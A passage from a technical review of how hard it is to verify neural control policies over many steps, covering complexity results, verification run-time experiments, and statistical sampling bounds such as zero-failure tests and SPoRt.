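Both proofs need either fractions with arbitrarily many digits or counters that can grow without limit. A computer that stores three numbers in 32 bits each has only $2^{96}$ states, or about $8\times10^{28}$, so a deterministic loop must eventually repeat one. An algorithm that follows the loop until a state repeats always gives an answer, though it may take longer than a human lifetime. The theorem therefore applies to an idealised model and, like the 3SAT construction, relies on networks that nobody would train to control a robot.

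Proving that a policy is safe can also be harder than proving that it is unsafe. A verifier that checks horizons of 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually find a violation if the policy is unsafe, but may run forever if it is safe. A problem is *semi-decidable* if a program can confirm every "yes" answer in this way. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that reaching an unsafe state is semi-decidable for a broad class of environments, including those that switch between several linear rules, as some models of adaptive cruise control do.

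Some safe policies have proofs that cover an unlimited horizon. Akintunde and colleagues (2018) describe a search that stops when another step adds no new reachable states, though for some systems this never happens. Finding an invariant set can also extend a proof to an unlimited horizon.

Here no algorithm works in every case, even though the verifier knows the policy and the environment exactly. This obstacle is unrelated to the one in the parking bay example, where the learner had only samples.

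### States in a table

The picture changes if the states are rows in a table. A fixed policy turns a Markov decision process into a *Markov chain*, in which each state $s$ has a fixed probability $P(s,s')$ of leading to each next state $s'$. Let $v_t(s)$ be the probability of a violation within $t$ steps from $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is unsafe. Otherwise $v_0(s)=0$ and

$$v_t(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,v_{t-1}(s').$$

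Suppose a robot is either clear of the wall, close to it or crashed. In each step, a clear robot stays clear with probability 0.9 and moves close to the wall with probability 0.1. A close robot moves clear with probability 0.8 and crashes with probability 0.2. The probability of a crash within one step is 0 from "clear" and 0.2 from "close". Within two steps it is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 from "clear" and still 0.2 from "close". Within three steps from "clear" it is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.038.

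Each step of this calculation takes at most $|S|^2$ multiplications, where $|S|$ is the number of states, so $k$ steps take at most $k\times|S|^2$. For the office robot, with 400 states and a horizon of 1,000 steps, that is 160 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second.

The number of paths still grows exponentially here, but paths that reach the same state at the same time have the same future, so the calculation can merge them. Even after a million steps, it has only 400 numbers to track. When the state consists of real numbers, two paths may never reach exactly the same point. In that case the calculation can't merge them, and the work grows exponentially with the horizon even though the rule hasn't changed.

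### Horizons written in binary

A problem described by a finite table can still be hard if the horizon is very long. A horizon of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write, so an algorithm that takes one step for each unit of the horizon has a running time exponential in the number of digits.

Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, study the harder task of finding the best policy for a given horizon. They recount that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that this problem is P-complete, and so solvable in polynomial time, if the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the table, but gave only an exponential upper bound for a horizon written in binary. Balaji and colleagues prove that, with a binary horizon, deciding whether a given first action is optimal is EXPTIME-complete. This also holds when the goal is to maximise the probability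 of reaching a target state within the horizon. Unlike the coNP results above, this result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproved assumption.

Certifying a finished policy is easier. Balaji and colleagues note that a computer can evaluate a fixed policy over such a horizon using polynomial memory. One difficulty is that exact probabilities can become very long. A value that halves at every step takes a million binary digits to write exactly after a million steps.

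Rounded values avoid this and also allow a shortcut. Squaring the matrix of transition probabilities gives the probabilities for two steps, squaring the result gives those for four, and 20 squarings cover more than a million steps. For the office robot, that takes about 1.3 billion multiplications, compared with 160 billion when computing one step at a time. The shortcut doesn't work for finding the best policy, because the best action in a state can depend on how many steps remain, so there is no single matrix to square.

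### States described by variables

The tabular calculation is quadratic in the number of states, so it can be exponential in the number of state variables. The administrator's problem with 30 machines has $2^{30}$ states. If every state can lead to every other, a single step takes about $10^{18}$ multiplications, or 37 years at a billion per second. With 10 machines, it takes about a million multiplications.

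*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* gives the worst-case complexity of working with the short description instead of the table. It distinguishes evaluating a given plan from deciding whether a good plan exists. Evaluating a plan without loops, or another compactly written plan, is *PP-complete*. PP contains questions about whether more than half of the possible outcomes count as a yes, and *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 2013) describes it as closely related to #P. A neural policy is also a compact description, so determining whether its probability of success exceeds a threshold raises similar difficulties.

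Putting probabilities in a specification thus makes certification harder in the same way for many decisions as for one. A single bad path refutes "never crash within $k$ steps", but to refute "crash with a probability of at most 1%", a verifier has to add up the probabilities of many paths. Similarly, for a single decision, the verifier only has to find one violating input to refute a specification without probabilities, but has to count all of them when the specification is probabilistic.

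Finding a plan is again harder than checking one. Goldsmith and colleagues report that, for compactly described problems, deciding whether a good plan exists is EXPTIME-complete in general and PSPACE-complete if the plan has polynomial depth.

With finitely many states, the problem is decidable even over an unlimited horizon. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* shows that it is PSPACE-complete for plans with loops in compactly described environments without randomness. Polynomial memory is enough because a program can simulate the run while storing only the current state, the plan's position and a step counter. With 30 yes-or-no variables, for example, a deterministic run must repeat a state within $2^{30}$ steps, so the state and counter together take about 60 bits. The simulation may still take exponential time.

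These are worst cases, and a compact description doesn't always raise the complexity. Evaluating plans that leave the order of some actions open, with success averaged over the possible orders, has the same complexity for tables and compact descriptions.

### Temporal formulas and the product construction

The calculation for Markov chains tracks only whether the robot has reached an unsafe state. For a temporal formula, it also has to track the state of the formula's automaton. For the button rule, $\mathsf{G}(\textit{pressed}\rightarrow\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{zone})$, the automaton needs three states:

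- *Waiting*: the robot hasn't pressed the button.
- *Armed*: it has pressed the button and hasn't been in the zone since.
- *Broken*: it has been in the zone at or after a press. The automaton never leaves this state.

The *product* of the Markov chain and the automaton has one state for every pair $(s,q)$ of an environment state $s$ and an automaton state $q$. When the environment moves to $s'$, the automaton moves to its next state based on whether *pressed* and *zone* are true in $s'$. The transition probabilities are the same as in the original chain. The current state now includes whether the robot has broken the rule, so the earlier calculation applies, with *broken* as the unsafe condition. The office robot's 400 states become 1,200, and each step takes up to nine times as many multiplications.

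Longer formulas can need far larger automata. Consider the rule that every alarm must be followed by a stop exactly $m$ steps later. The formula needs $m$ copies of "next", so its length is roughly proportional to $m$. But the automaton has to track whether there was an alarm at each of the last $m$ steps, which takes at least $2^m$ states. For $m=10$ that is 1,024, and for $m=30$ it is more than a billion. The automaton's size therefore grows exponentially with the formula's length, even if the environment has only a few states and the policy is trivial.

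Rules without a deadline, such as $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\textit{up}$ for the pendulum, can't be reduced to reaching a *broken* state, because no finite run breaks them. Checking them requires automata that read infinite runs. Schilling and Zimmermann use Büchi automata, which accept a run if they can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it.

### Policies with memory and several agents

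The policies discussed so far choose an action from the current observation alone. A *recurrent* network also keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, which it updates at each step and uses in the next decision. This can help a robot whose sensors don't show everything, because the robot can remember a person who has just walked behind a pillar.

The verifier treats the policy's hidden state as part of the state of the closed loop, so if the environment has 13 variables and the policy stores 64 numbers, the loop has 77 variables. In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) criticise an earlier method that converts the recurrent network into a feedforward one, because the converted network grows with every step. If a verifier did this separately for each decision, the tenth decision would need ten copies of the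 network, and the first ten decisions would need 55 in total. Their method reuses the hidden state from the previous step, so ten decisions need only ten copies.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, extend this to several agents that share an environment, each with its own policy and memory. They prove that checking a linear temporal formula over a fixed number of steps is decidable, and that the number of variables in the encoding grows linearly with the number of steps. Some of these variables are binary, so the number of on-off patterns can still grow exponentially, up to $2^{mnk}$ for $m$ agents with $n$ units each over $k$ steps. Doubling the number of agents therefore raises this limit as much as doubling the horizon. Without a fixed horizon, the problem is undecidable, even for one agent without memory.

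They also describe a faster method that gives up completeness. It computes a range for every variable at one step and uses these ranges to compute the ranges for the next. Errors can build up along the way, as one of their examples shows. A small recurrent network receives two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1 and updates its output $z$ by

$$z_t=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+z_{t-1}\big),\qquad z_0=0 .$$

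The first inner term is never larger than the second, so $z$ stays at 0. The method treats the two terms as independent, with ranges from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 2, so its bound allows $z$ to rise by 1 at every step. It can prove that $z$ is at most 2 after two steps, but after three steps its upper limit is 3 and the result is inconclusive. An exact encoding proves the rule at any fixed step, but the search it requires may be exponentially large.

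When states are listed in a table, memory and additional agents multiply their number. Three robots with ten memory states each turn an environment of 400 states into a product with 400,000 states. If each robot's position is also part of the state, the number of environment states is exponential in the number of robots. The time needed to check given policies remains polynomial in the size of the table. Finding a good policy can be harder, even for a single robot. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* shows that when the robot sees only part of the state, deciding whether a good looping plan of polynomial size exists is NP-complete.

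In the following table, $n$ is the number of ReLU units, $k$ the horizon and $b$ the number of possible responses per step. The last column gives the worst case for the direct algorithms.

| Setting | Specification | Complexity | In the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU policy alone | One decision | coNP-complete | $n$ |
| ReLU policy, piecewise-linear environment | No unsafe state within $k$ steps | coNP-complete | $n\times k$ |
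| Same | "Every path" and "some path" mixed, up to $k$ steps | PSPACE-hard, in coNEXPTIME | $k$, with base $b$, for the size of the encoding |
| Same | No unsafe state ever | Undecidable | No algorithm exists |
| Several ReLU policies with memory | Linear temporal formula over $k$ steps | Decidable | Agents × $n\times k$ |
| Table of states, fixed policy | Probability of a violation within $k$ steps | About $k\times\lvert S\rvert^2$ operations | Nothing |
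| Same, $k$ written in binary | Same | Polynomial memory | Number of digits in $k$ |
| Table of states, searching for the best policy, $k$ written in binary | Highest reward or chance of reaching a target | EXPTIME-complete | Number of digits in $k$ |
| Table of states, fixed policy | Probability of breaking a temporal formula within $k$ steps | Same calculation on the product | Length of the formula |
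| States described by variables, fixed plan without loops | Probability of success above a threshold | PP-complete | Number of state variables |
| States described by variables, fixed plan with loops, no randomness | Success with no time limit | PSPACE-complete | Number of state variables |

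## Run-time experiments: what verification tools manage on trained policies

The complexity proofs concern worst-case policies and environments. Trained policies may be much easier to verify, which we can test by timing the tools on them. Most published timings come from small networks and short horizons, but a few experiments vary one quantity at a time and show how quickly run time grows.

### Collision avoidance over six steps

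The VerticalCAS experiment by Akintunde and colleagues gives the clearest measurements of how verification time grows with the horizon. In it, a pilot has three possible responses to each piece of advice. The policy consists of nine networks, one for each possible previous piece of advice. Each network has five hidden layers of 20 units and takes three inputs: the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate, and the time until the two aircraft lose their horizontal separation. The system gives advice once per second, so each step is one second.

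At the start, the aircraft is 129 to 133 feet above the intruder, 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation, and descending at one of four speeds. The rule is that after exactly $k$ steps the aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart vertically. With a descent of 19.5 feet per second, the aircraft stays safe throughout, so the verifier has to prove that no violation exists. It took these times, in seconds:

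| Steps $k$ | Response sequences | Separate programs, eight at a time | Separate programs, one at a time | Single program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 27 | 10.7 | 26.1 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 81 | 39.6 | 109.9 | over 7,200 |
| 5 | 243 | 145.6 | 433.5 | over 7,200 |
| 6 | 729 | 797.4 | 2,174 | over 7,200 |

The two encodings described earlier are the separate programs, one for each response sequence, and the single program. The single program grows linearly, from about 3,200 constraints at one step to 14,500 at four, but its solving time rises from 23 seconds at three steps to more than two hours at four. The size of an encoding is evidently a poor guide to its solving time.

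The average time per sequence (the fourth column divided by the second) rises from 0.24 seconds at one step to 3.0 seconds at six, while the number of sequences rises from 3 to 729. Most of the growth in total time therefore comes from the pilot's choices, and relatively little from the longer chain of network decisions inside each program.

Finding a violation took far less time than proving there was none. With a descent of 28.5 feet per second, the aircraft is inside the 100-foot zone from step 2 to step 5. The one-at-a-time method found the violation at step 5 in 2.2 seconds, because the first sequence it tried contained one. Proving safety at the same step for the slower descent took 433.5 seconds.

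In one of the violations, each piece of advice is reasonable but the first comes too late, much like the robot's braking. The aircraft descends at 22.5 feet per second, and the policy advises a climb at each of the first three steps. The pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, which takes almost three seconds to stop the descent. By then the aircraft has dropped about 31 feet and is 97.7 feet above the intruder.

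Six steps end 19 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, when a small vertical distance becomes dangerous. Each extra step roughly quadrupled the parallel method's running time. At that rate, covering all 25 seconds would take about seven million years, so this method can't certify the encounter, though another might. The proofs also depend on the solver's arithmetic. Akintunde and colleagues used the solver's default setting, which accepts a constraint as satisfied if the error is below one millionth.

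### Policies with memory

A better encoding can slow the growth considerably. Hosseini and colleagues compared three methods on a simulated lunar lander in wind, controlled by a policy with two recurrent layers of 32 units. The rule limits how far the lander may tilt after exactly $t$ steps. For a limit of 6 degrees and a cutoff of 10,000 seconds, the times in seconds were:

| Steps $t$ | Converted to a feedforward network | Hidden state reused | Hidden state reused, ranges computed first |
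|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 2 | 195.3 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1,728.7 | 49.1 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | timeout | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 8 | timeout | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

The first method is the conversion that Hosseini and Lomuscio criticised, and the second is their replacement for it. The third adds the step-by-step ranges described earlier. These ranges alone settle the question for the first three steps. After that they are too loose to settle it, but they still show that some ReLU units are always on or always off, so the solver needs no on-off variables for those units.

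Each extra step multiplied the run time by an average of 4.4 with the first method and 1.8 with the second. With the third, the factor was about 1.5 from the fourth step onwards. At that rate, the 10,000-second cutoff would allow fewer than 20 steps, which is only the beginning of a landing. The proofs cover a piecewise-linear approximation of the lander's motion because the original equations contain sines and cosines.

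The same tool can sometimes prove that a policy will obey a rule indefinitely, by finding an invariant set. Hosseini and colleagues tried this on a cart that balances a pole, with three policies and four limits on the pole's angle. The tool easily verified a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units. A policy with one layer of 32 units was much harder to check, and some of its runs timed out. Both policies have 32 recurrent units, so the trained weights or the arrangement of the units must also matter.

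The formula for this task limits the pole's angle in only one direction, so a pole that leans too far the other way still satisfies it as written. This is a small example of the specification errors discussed earlier, and it appears in a paper by specialists in temporal logic.

Long horizons are even harder to verify with several agents. In another experiment, two or four agents with small recurrent policies had to cover a set of landmarks, and the rules combined "always" and "eventually" over windows of up to nine steps. Hosseini and colleagues report that verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

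### Decision trees in place of networks

These methods unroll the closed loop, so a longer horizon requires more copies of the policy. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues avoid unrolling by grouping the states and checking only single steps between groups.

For example, a robot might move towards a wall in steps of fixed length. The program might begin with three groups of states: "far" (more than one step from the wall), "near" (within one step) and "crashed". For each pair of groups, a solver decides whether the policy can, in one step, take the robot from some state in the first to some state in the second. From "far", the robot can't reach the wall in one step. If the solver also finds no state in "near" from which the policy drives into the wall, these single-step checks prove that the robot can never crash, however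 long it runs.

The groups can be too coarse. Suppose the policy wrongly drives forward when the wall is less than 0.2 steps away, but the robot always stops at 0.5 steps and turns. The graph of groups then contains a path from "far" through "near" to "crashed", although no real trajectory follows it. The program checks the path, finds that it isn't real, and adds a condition that splits "near" into smaller groups. $m$ conditions can produce up to $2^m$ groups, so this method also has an exponential worst case, but the exponent is the number of conditions the proof needs, not the number of steps.

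Earlier researchers had applied this technique, *policy predicate abstraction*, to neural policies, and Jain and colleagues extended it to *tree ensembles*. A decision tree compares state variables with thresholds, one after another, then outputs a number. For each action, the ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees, and it picks the action with the highest total. Such a policy divides the state space into boxes and gives every state in a box the same scores, which suits a solver that works with boxes.

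One of Jain and colleagues' test problems uses the Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot that can go forward, turn left or turn right. Earlier work had checked whether the robot ever drives into a wall directly in front of it, which is a single-decision property. Jain and colleagues check whether it ever drives into a wall that is $k$ steps ahead, which is a trajectory property. The other problems are two standard planning tasks and a logistics task based on an application at Airbus, where aircraft parts arrive in one order and a factory needs them in another. In the logistics task, a state is unsafe if every storage rack is full.

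They trained the trees to imitate neural policies, then tried to verify both within limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. The trees were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify and performed the tasks about as well as the networks. A solver designed for trees was at least ten times as fast as two general-purpose solvers on all but the smallest problems. Their method and nuXmv, an established general verification tool, each did well on problems where the other struggled. The method in nuXmv most similar to theirs solved none of the problems.

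For an engineer who can choose the form of the policy, this may be a larger gain than any improvement in a neural verifier. But a proof about the trees doesn't apply to the network they imitate, so the engineer has to deploy the trees. The states in these tasks consist of a modest number of meaningful variables, and it's unclear whether trees could match a network that works from camera images. Jain and colleagues also left out a sliding-tile puzzle on which neither kind of policy performed reasonably, so the comparison covers only tasks that both could learn. Their encoding of a linear condition on the state takes time exponential in the number of variables in the condition, which they consider acceptable because such conditions usually involve few variables.

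### Growth with the number of inputs

There is less evidence on input dimension, although the theory is just as discouraging. In their study of counting, Marzari and colleagues timed an exact counter on networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. The counter took between 196 and 234 minutes on three networks with 2 inputs, but hadn't finished after 24 hours on any of the three networks with 5 inputs or the one with 10.

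This is consistent with exponential growth but doesn't measure it, since a timeout shows only that the answer would have taken longer. The networks were also random, and trained ones could be easier or harder, but the counter did no better on five of the ACAS Xu networks, which also have 5 inputs. The property in that test, $\phi_2$, concerns a distant intruder much slower than the aircraft, and 34 of the 45 networks violate it. Verifiers can thus establish that violations exist in networks where the exact counter can't count them within a day.

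An approximate method can save time by skipping the most intricate parts of the border between safe and violating inputs. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares exact and approximate methods on VCAS, a vertical collision avoidance task. Exact enumeration took 6,352 seconds to map the whole violating region. PREMAP, which fits simple shapes inside the region, covered 90.8% of it in 12.8 seconds, about 500 times as fast, and marked no safe input as violating.

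Covering 90.8% of the violating inputs is enough for an engineer who wants to know where a policy tends to fail and which situations to train it on, but it doesn't certify safety, because the map doesn't distinguish the remaining 9.2% from safe inputs. On the other tasks in the comparison, PREMAP covered only 75% to 79% and took up to 656 seconds. The survey gives no exact results for those tasks, so these percentages are presumably based on an estimate of the region's size.

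The survey compares verifiers from VNN-COMP, an international competition for neural network verification, on the simpler question of whether any violation exists. It tests them on the ACAS Xu networks and on policies that control an aircraft joining a formation, a cart with a pole and a lunar lander. Many tools perform similarly on ACAS Xu but differ widely on the other policies. Tools based on linear bounds scale better than exact solvers as the number of properties grows, especially α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl. Developers have had years to tune their tools to ACAS Xu, a standard test since 2017, so a fast run time on it may be a poor guide to the run time on a new policy.

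Every policy in this comparison is a fully connected ReLU network that chooses from a list of actions, and every property concerns a single decision under sensor noise. The survey found no standard benchmark for rules that span many steps. Marzari and colleagues say this is because it is hard to agree on how to model the way the environment changes, its uncertainty and the temporal rule.

The experiments above model their environments differently. One replaces a pilot's range of accelerations with three values, another replaces a lander's equations with straight-line pieces, and a third uses a hand-written model of a factory. A faster time may therefore reflect a simpler environment, a narrower set of starting states or a weaker rule. For a single decision, two teams can make sure they are solving the same problem by exchanging a network file and two lists of inequalities.

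### A study of 1,600 training runs

Most verification papers test a handful of policies. In the ε-retrain study, Marzari and colleagues applied verification to policies from many training runs, 50 for each method on each task, to find out whether a change to training makes policies safer.

The method changes where some training episodes begin. Whenever the agent violates the behavioural preference, the program draws a small box around the state just before the violation, for example 0.05 wide in every input. It merges boxes that are nearly the same. Some later episodes begin inside one of these boxes, so the agent practises the situations in which it failed. The share of such episodes shrinks as training goes on.

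The study added this to four standard training algorithms. PPO and TRPO treat violations as a penalty in the reward, and their "Lagrangian" versions use the adjustable penalty described earlier. For the mobile robot, which has 22 inputs and sets its own forward and turning speeds, Marzari and colleagues then used a verification tool to measure how often the finished policies broke a collision rule in three of the boxes. The rule was that the policy's speeds must stay below the lowest values that would cause a collision. The average violation rates were:

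| Algorithm | Region 1: standard / retrained | Region 2: standard / retrained | Region 3: standard / retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.012% / 0.007% | 0.017% / 0.011% | 0.59% / 0.22% |
| TRPO | 0.015% / 0.014% | 0.69% / 0.67% | 0.8% / 1% |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 0.013% / 0.006% | 0.05% / 0% | 0.1% / 0.012% |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 0.00005% / 0.0004% | 0.012% / 0.007% | 0.58% / 0.46% |

Retraining gave the lower rate in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The exceptions are TRPO in the third region and Lagrangian TRPO in the first, where retraining made the rate eight times as high, though still tiny. Retraining helped PPO consistently, but its benefit for TRPO is doubtful because two of the three differences are very small. The table reports averages without their spread, so a few bad runs could account for some of the gaps.

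The choice of regions may also favour retraining. All three came from the retrained agents' training. Those agents could start episodes in such regions, while the standard agents reached them only by chance. A fairer test would add regions where the standard agents had failed.

The tool measured only single decisions in three small regions of a 22-dimensional input space. If every input ranges from 0 to 1, a box 0.05 wide in each dimension fills about $2\times10^{-29}$ of that space. Merged boxes are larger but still fill a tiny fraction of it. The tool didn't check any trajectories, and Marzari and colleagues' interpretation of the rates as collision probabilities has the problems described earlier. The policies did not generally satisfy the rule even inside the boxes. Only one of the 24 averages is zero, so for every other group a yes-or-no verifier would have reported a violation in at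 least one policy.

With the Lagrangian algorithms, retraining reduced the share of training steps that violated the constraint for both running robots, in one case from 57% to 4%. On the power grid, however, it raised the share from 44% to 59% for PPO and from 58% to 79% for TRPO. Starting an episode with the grid already unstable makes further violations likely, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on real equipment. Marzari and colleagues report that the retrained agents eventually learned to manage the grid, while the standard Lagrangian agents did not manage it efficiently.

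They also ran policies on a real robot, in a few difficult situations with some of its laser readings blocked. The retrained policy took longer, safer routes where the standard one drove straight into an obstacle. They used TRPO for this test, the algorithm for which verification had shown almost no difference between the two. The published numbers are not enough to tell whether the three regions left out what mattered on the real robot or the few hand-picked situations were unrepresentative.

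### Measured growth and worst-case growth

One can test for exponential growth in verification time by doubling the horizon repeatedly. Each doubling multiplies the time by the same factor if the time grows as a fixed power of the number of steps, and by an increasing factor if it grows exponentially. For the lunar lander with the hidden state reused, the time increased by a factor of 2.2 from 1 step to 2, 3.9 from 2 to 4, and 6.8 from 4 to 8. This fits the worst-case theory, but ten horizons on one policy are a small sample.

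The VerticalCAS times grow differently when measured per sequence of pilot responses. The average time for one sequence rose by a factor of 2.5 from 1 step to 2, by 2.3 from 2 to 4, and by 3.1 from 3 to 6. Up to six steps, growth looks somewhere between linear and quadratic. The 100 units that produce each piece of advice have up to $2^{600}$ on-off patterns over six steps, or about $4\times10^{180}$, yet the solver solved each program in about three seconds.

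The solver could do this largely because the starting set was small. When the altitude varies by only four feet and the climb rate is a single number, most units stay on or off throughout, and the solver can use the ranges computed beforehand to remove them from the search. A proof of safety still has to check every sequence of pilot responses, whether in separate programs or in one.

A small starting set also limits how much the certificate covers. The system handles altitude differences from 3,000 feet below to 3,000 feet above, which makes 1,500 strips of four feet. If each strip took as long as the one in the experiment, checking the sixth step alone would take two weeks for a single climb rate and a single time to closest approach. Strips far from the danger zone would surely take less time. But the climb rate and the time to closest approach also vary continuously, so a complete certificate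 would need ranges for them as well, and wider ranges leave more units undecided.

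## Statistical tests: what sampled runs can certify

A tester who accepts a small, stated chance of error can avoid most of this work. For the VerticalCAS encounter, the tester chooses the altitude, the climb rate and the pilot's responses at random, simulates all 25 seconds, and repeats this a few thousand times. The result is an upper limit on the probability of a violation, which is weaker than a proof that no violation exists.

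### The zero-failure bound

Let $p$ be the true probability that a run violates the specification. If the runs are independent, all $N$ of them are clean with probability $(1-p)^N$. The tester wants this to be at most $\delta$, which requires

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)} .$$

At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), ruling out a violation probability of 0.001 or more takes 2,995 clean runs, and ruling out one in a million takes about 3 million. As a rule of thumb, $N$ clean runs put $p$ below $3/N$.

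"95% confidence" means that if $p$ were 0.001 or higher, a clean record of 2,995 runs would occur at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this policy has a 95% chance of being safe enough. That chance also depends on how common safe policies are among those people test.

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, prove the same formula for runs of a reinforcement learning policy, along with a version that allows $k$ failures:

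$$\delta=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{N-i}.$$

With one failure, certifying $p<0.001$ at 95% confidence takes about 4,740 runs, and with two it takes about 6,290. Raising the confidence level also takes relatively few extra runs. Cloete and colleagues use 99.99999%, which would take about 16,100 runs with no failures for the same bound on $p$. The test needs the most runs when failures must be very rare, because lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many runs.

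The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of state variables, because each run counts only as clean or not. A policy with 22 inputs takes as many runs as one with two, and the formula applies equally to a robot or a language-model agent. The horizon affects only the length of each run, so simulation time grows linearly with it. For VerticalCAS, 2,995 runs of 25 steps take about 75,000 decisions, whereas the exact method would take seven million years, extrapolating from its measured times. But the exact method determines whether a violation is possible, while random runs can only show that one is unlikely. If exactly one of the roughly 850 billion sequences of 25 pilot responses led to a violation, and all were equally likely, an exact method would find it but random tests almost certainly would not.

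The formula applies only to a single policy chosen before the tester sees any results. Suppose an engineer tests 20 policies, each with a violation probability of exactly 0.001, and reports only those with no observed violations. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The same problem arises if the engineer repairs a policy after every failed test and tries again. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of tests corrects for this. With 20 tests, each takes 5,989 runs instead of 2,995.

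The bound also applies only to the distribution of situations that the tester sampled. A robot that always crashes from one starting position in 10,000 has a 74% chance of passing a test of 2,995 runs. If it then moves to a building where every tenth run starts from such a position, it will crash in 10% of runs, although the certificate remains correct for the old building. Bak and Tran's 150 million simulated ACAS Xu encounters included no collision of a fast aircraft. If they had fixed the speed limit in advance, the bound would have put the probability of such a collision below 2 in 100 million per encounter, but their backward search found one.

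### Small risks over many steps

If each step fails with probability $q$, independently of the others, a run of $T$ steps fails with probability $1-(1-q)^T$, so a risk of 0.0001 per step becomes 63% over 10,000 steps. To keep the risk of a 10,000-step run below 1%, the risk per step has to be about one in a million.

Certifying a per-step risk this small takes about 3 million clean steps. Testing whole runs takes about as much simulation, because certifying a per-run risk below 1% takes 299 clean runs, which at 10,000 steps each total about 3 million steps.

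Counting whole runs is still the better test, because the steps within a run usually aren't independent. A robot that averages one violation per 10,000 steps averages one violation per 10,000-step run. It might commit exactly one in every run, or 10,000 in one run and none in the next 9,999, so the share of runs with a violation could be anything from 0.01% to 100%. Counting whole runs measures this share directly, without assuming anything about how the steps depend on each other.

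### Judging a new policy from old runs

Each new policy needs its own runs, which is a problem if an untested policy could break the robot. An engineer may already have thousands of recorded runs of an older policy and want to reuse them. The standard technique is *importance sampling*, which weights each old run according to how likely the new policy would have been to produce it.

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, its actions and its transitions. The starting state and the transitions depend only on the environment, so they cancel when one divides the new probability by the old one. What remains is the weight

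$$w=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

The average over all runs, counting each run with a violation as $w$ and each clean run as 0, estimates the new policy's violation probability. This estimate is correct on average but can be almost useless for any single dataset.

Suppose the old policy turned left or right with equal probability at every step, and the new one always turns left. An old run that turned left every time has a weight of $2^T$, and every other run has a weight of 0. The first kind occurs with probability $2^{-T}$, so the mean weight is 1, the mean of its square is $2^{-T}\times 4^T=2^T$, and the variance is

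$$2^T-1 .$$

At $T=20$ this is 1,048,575. Only about one old run in a million contains any information about the new policy, so collecting 2,995 useful runs would take about 3.1 billion old ones.

With 10,000 old runs, there is a 99% chance that none turned left every time. The estimated violation probability is then exactly zero, even if the new policy always crashes.

When the two policies are more similar, the same problem appears at longer horizons. If the old policy chose the new policy's action 90% of the time, the variance is only about 7 at 20 steps but exceeds a billion at 200 steps. The engineer can avoid this exponential growth with the horizon by running the new policy instead of relying on another policy's runs.

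### A limit on how far the new policy may differ

SPoRt, short for "Safe Policy Ratio", keeps the new policy close enough to the old one for a guarantee to carry over. Cloete and colleagues start from a base policy that testing has shown to be fairly safe. They then require that the new policy never choose any action with more than $\alpha$ times the base policy's probability:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)}\ \le\ \alpha\qquad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a .$$

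No trajectory of $T$ steps can then be more than $\alpha^T$ times as likely as before. Adding up the probabilities of all violating trajectories gives

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}\ \le\ \varepsilon_{\text{base}}\;\alpha^T ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the violation probability. The engineer knows this limit before running the new policy even once and doesn't need a model of the environment, provided that the environment stays the same.

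The horizon severely restricts $\alpha$. Suppose the base policy has a limit of 0.9% and the engineer will accept 10%. Then $\alpha$ can be at most 1.12 for 21 steps and 1.024 for 100 steps. For 1,000 steps the maximum is 1.0024, which allows almost no change.

To enforce the limit on the ratio, the program replaces the new policy's action probabilities at every step with the closest ones that satisfy the limit, which takes milliseconds. Both policies must choose their actions at random, here from normal distributions. The deployed policy's distribution must be narrower than the base policy's, because otherwise the ratio would grow without limit for extreme actions. A training algorithm called Projected PPO runs only these adjusted policies, so the guarantee also holds during training.

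Cloete and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. To shorten the task, they had the robot make decisions a tenth as often as usual, and cut the time limit from 100 steps to 21 after finding that a typical run took 14. They obtained the limit of 0.9% from about 10,000 runs of the base policy.

At $\alpha=1.12$, the average time to the goal fell by 2%, from 14.0 to 13.7 steps, while the guaranteed limit rose to 10%, eleven times its previous value. That gain in speed is too small to justify the weaker guarantee. At $\alpha$ of about 1.25, the limit reached 100% and so guaranteed nothing.

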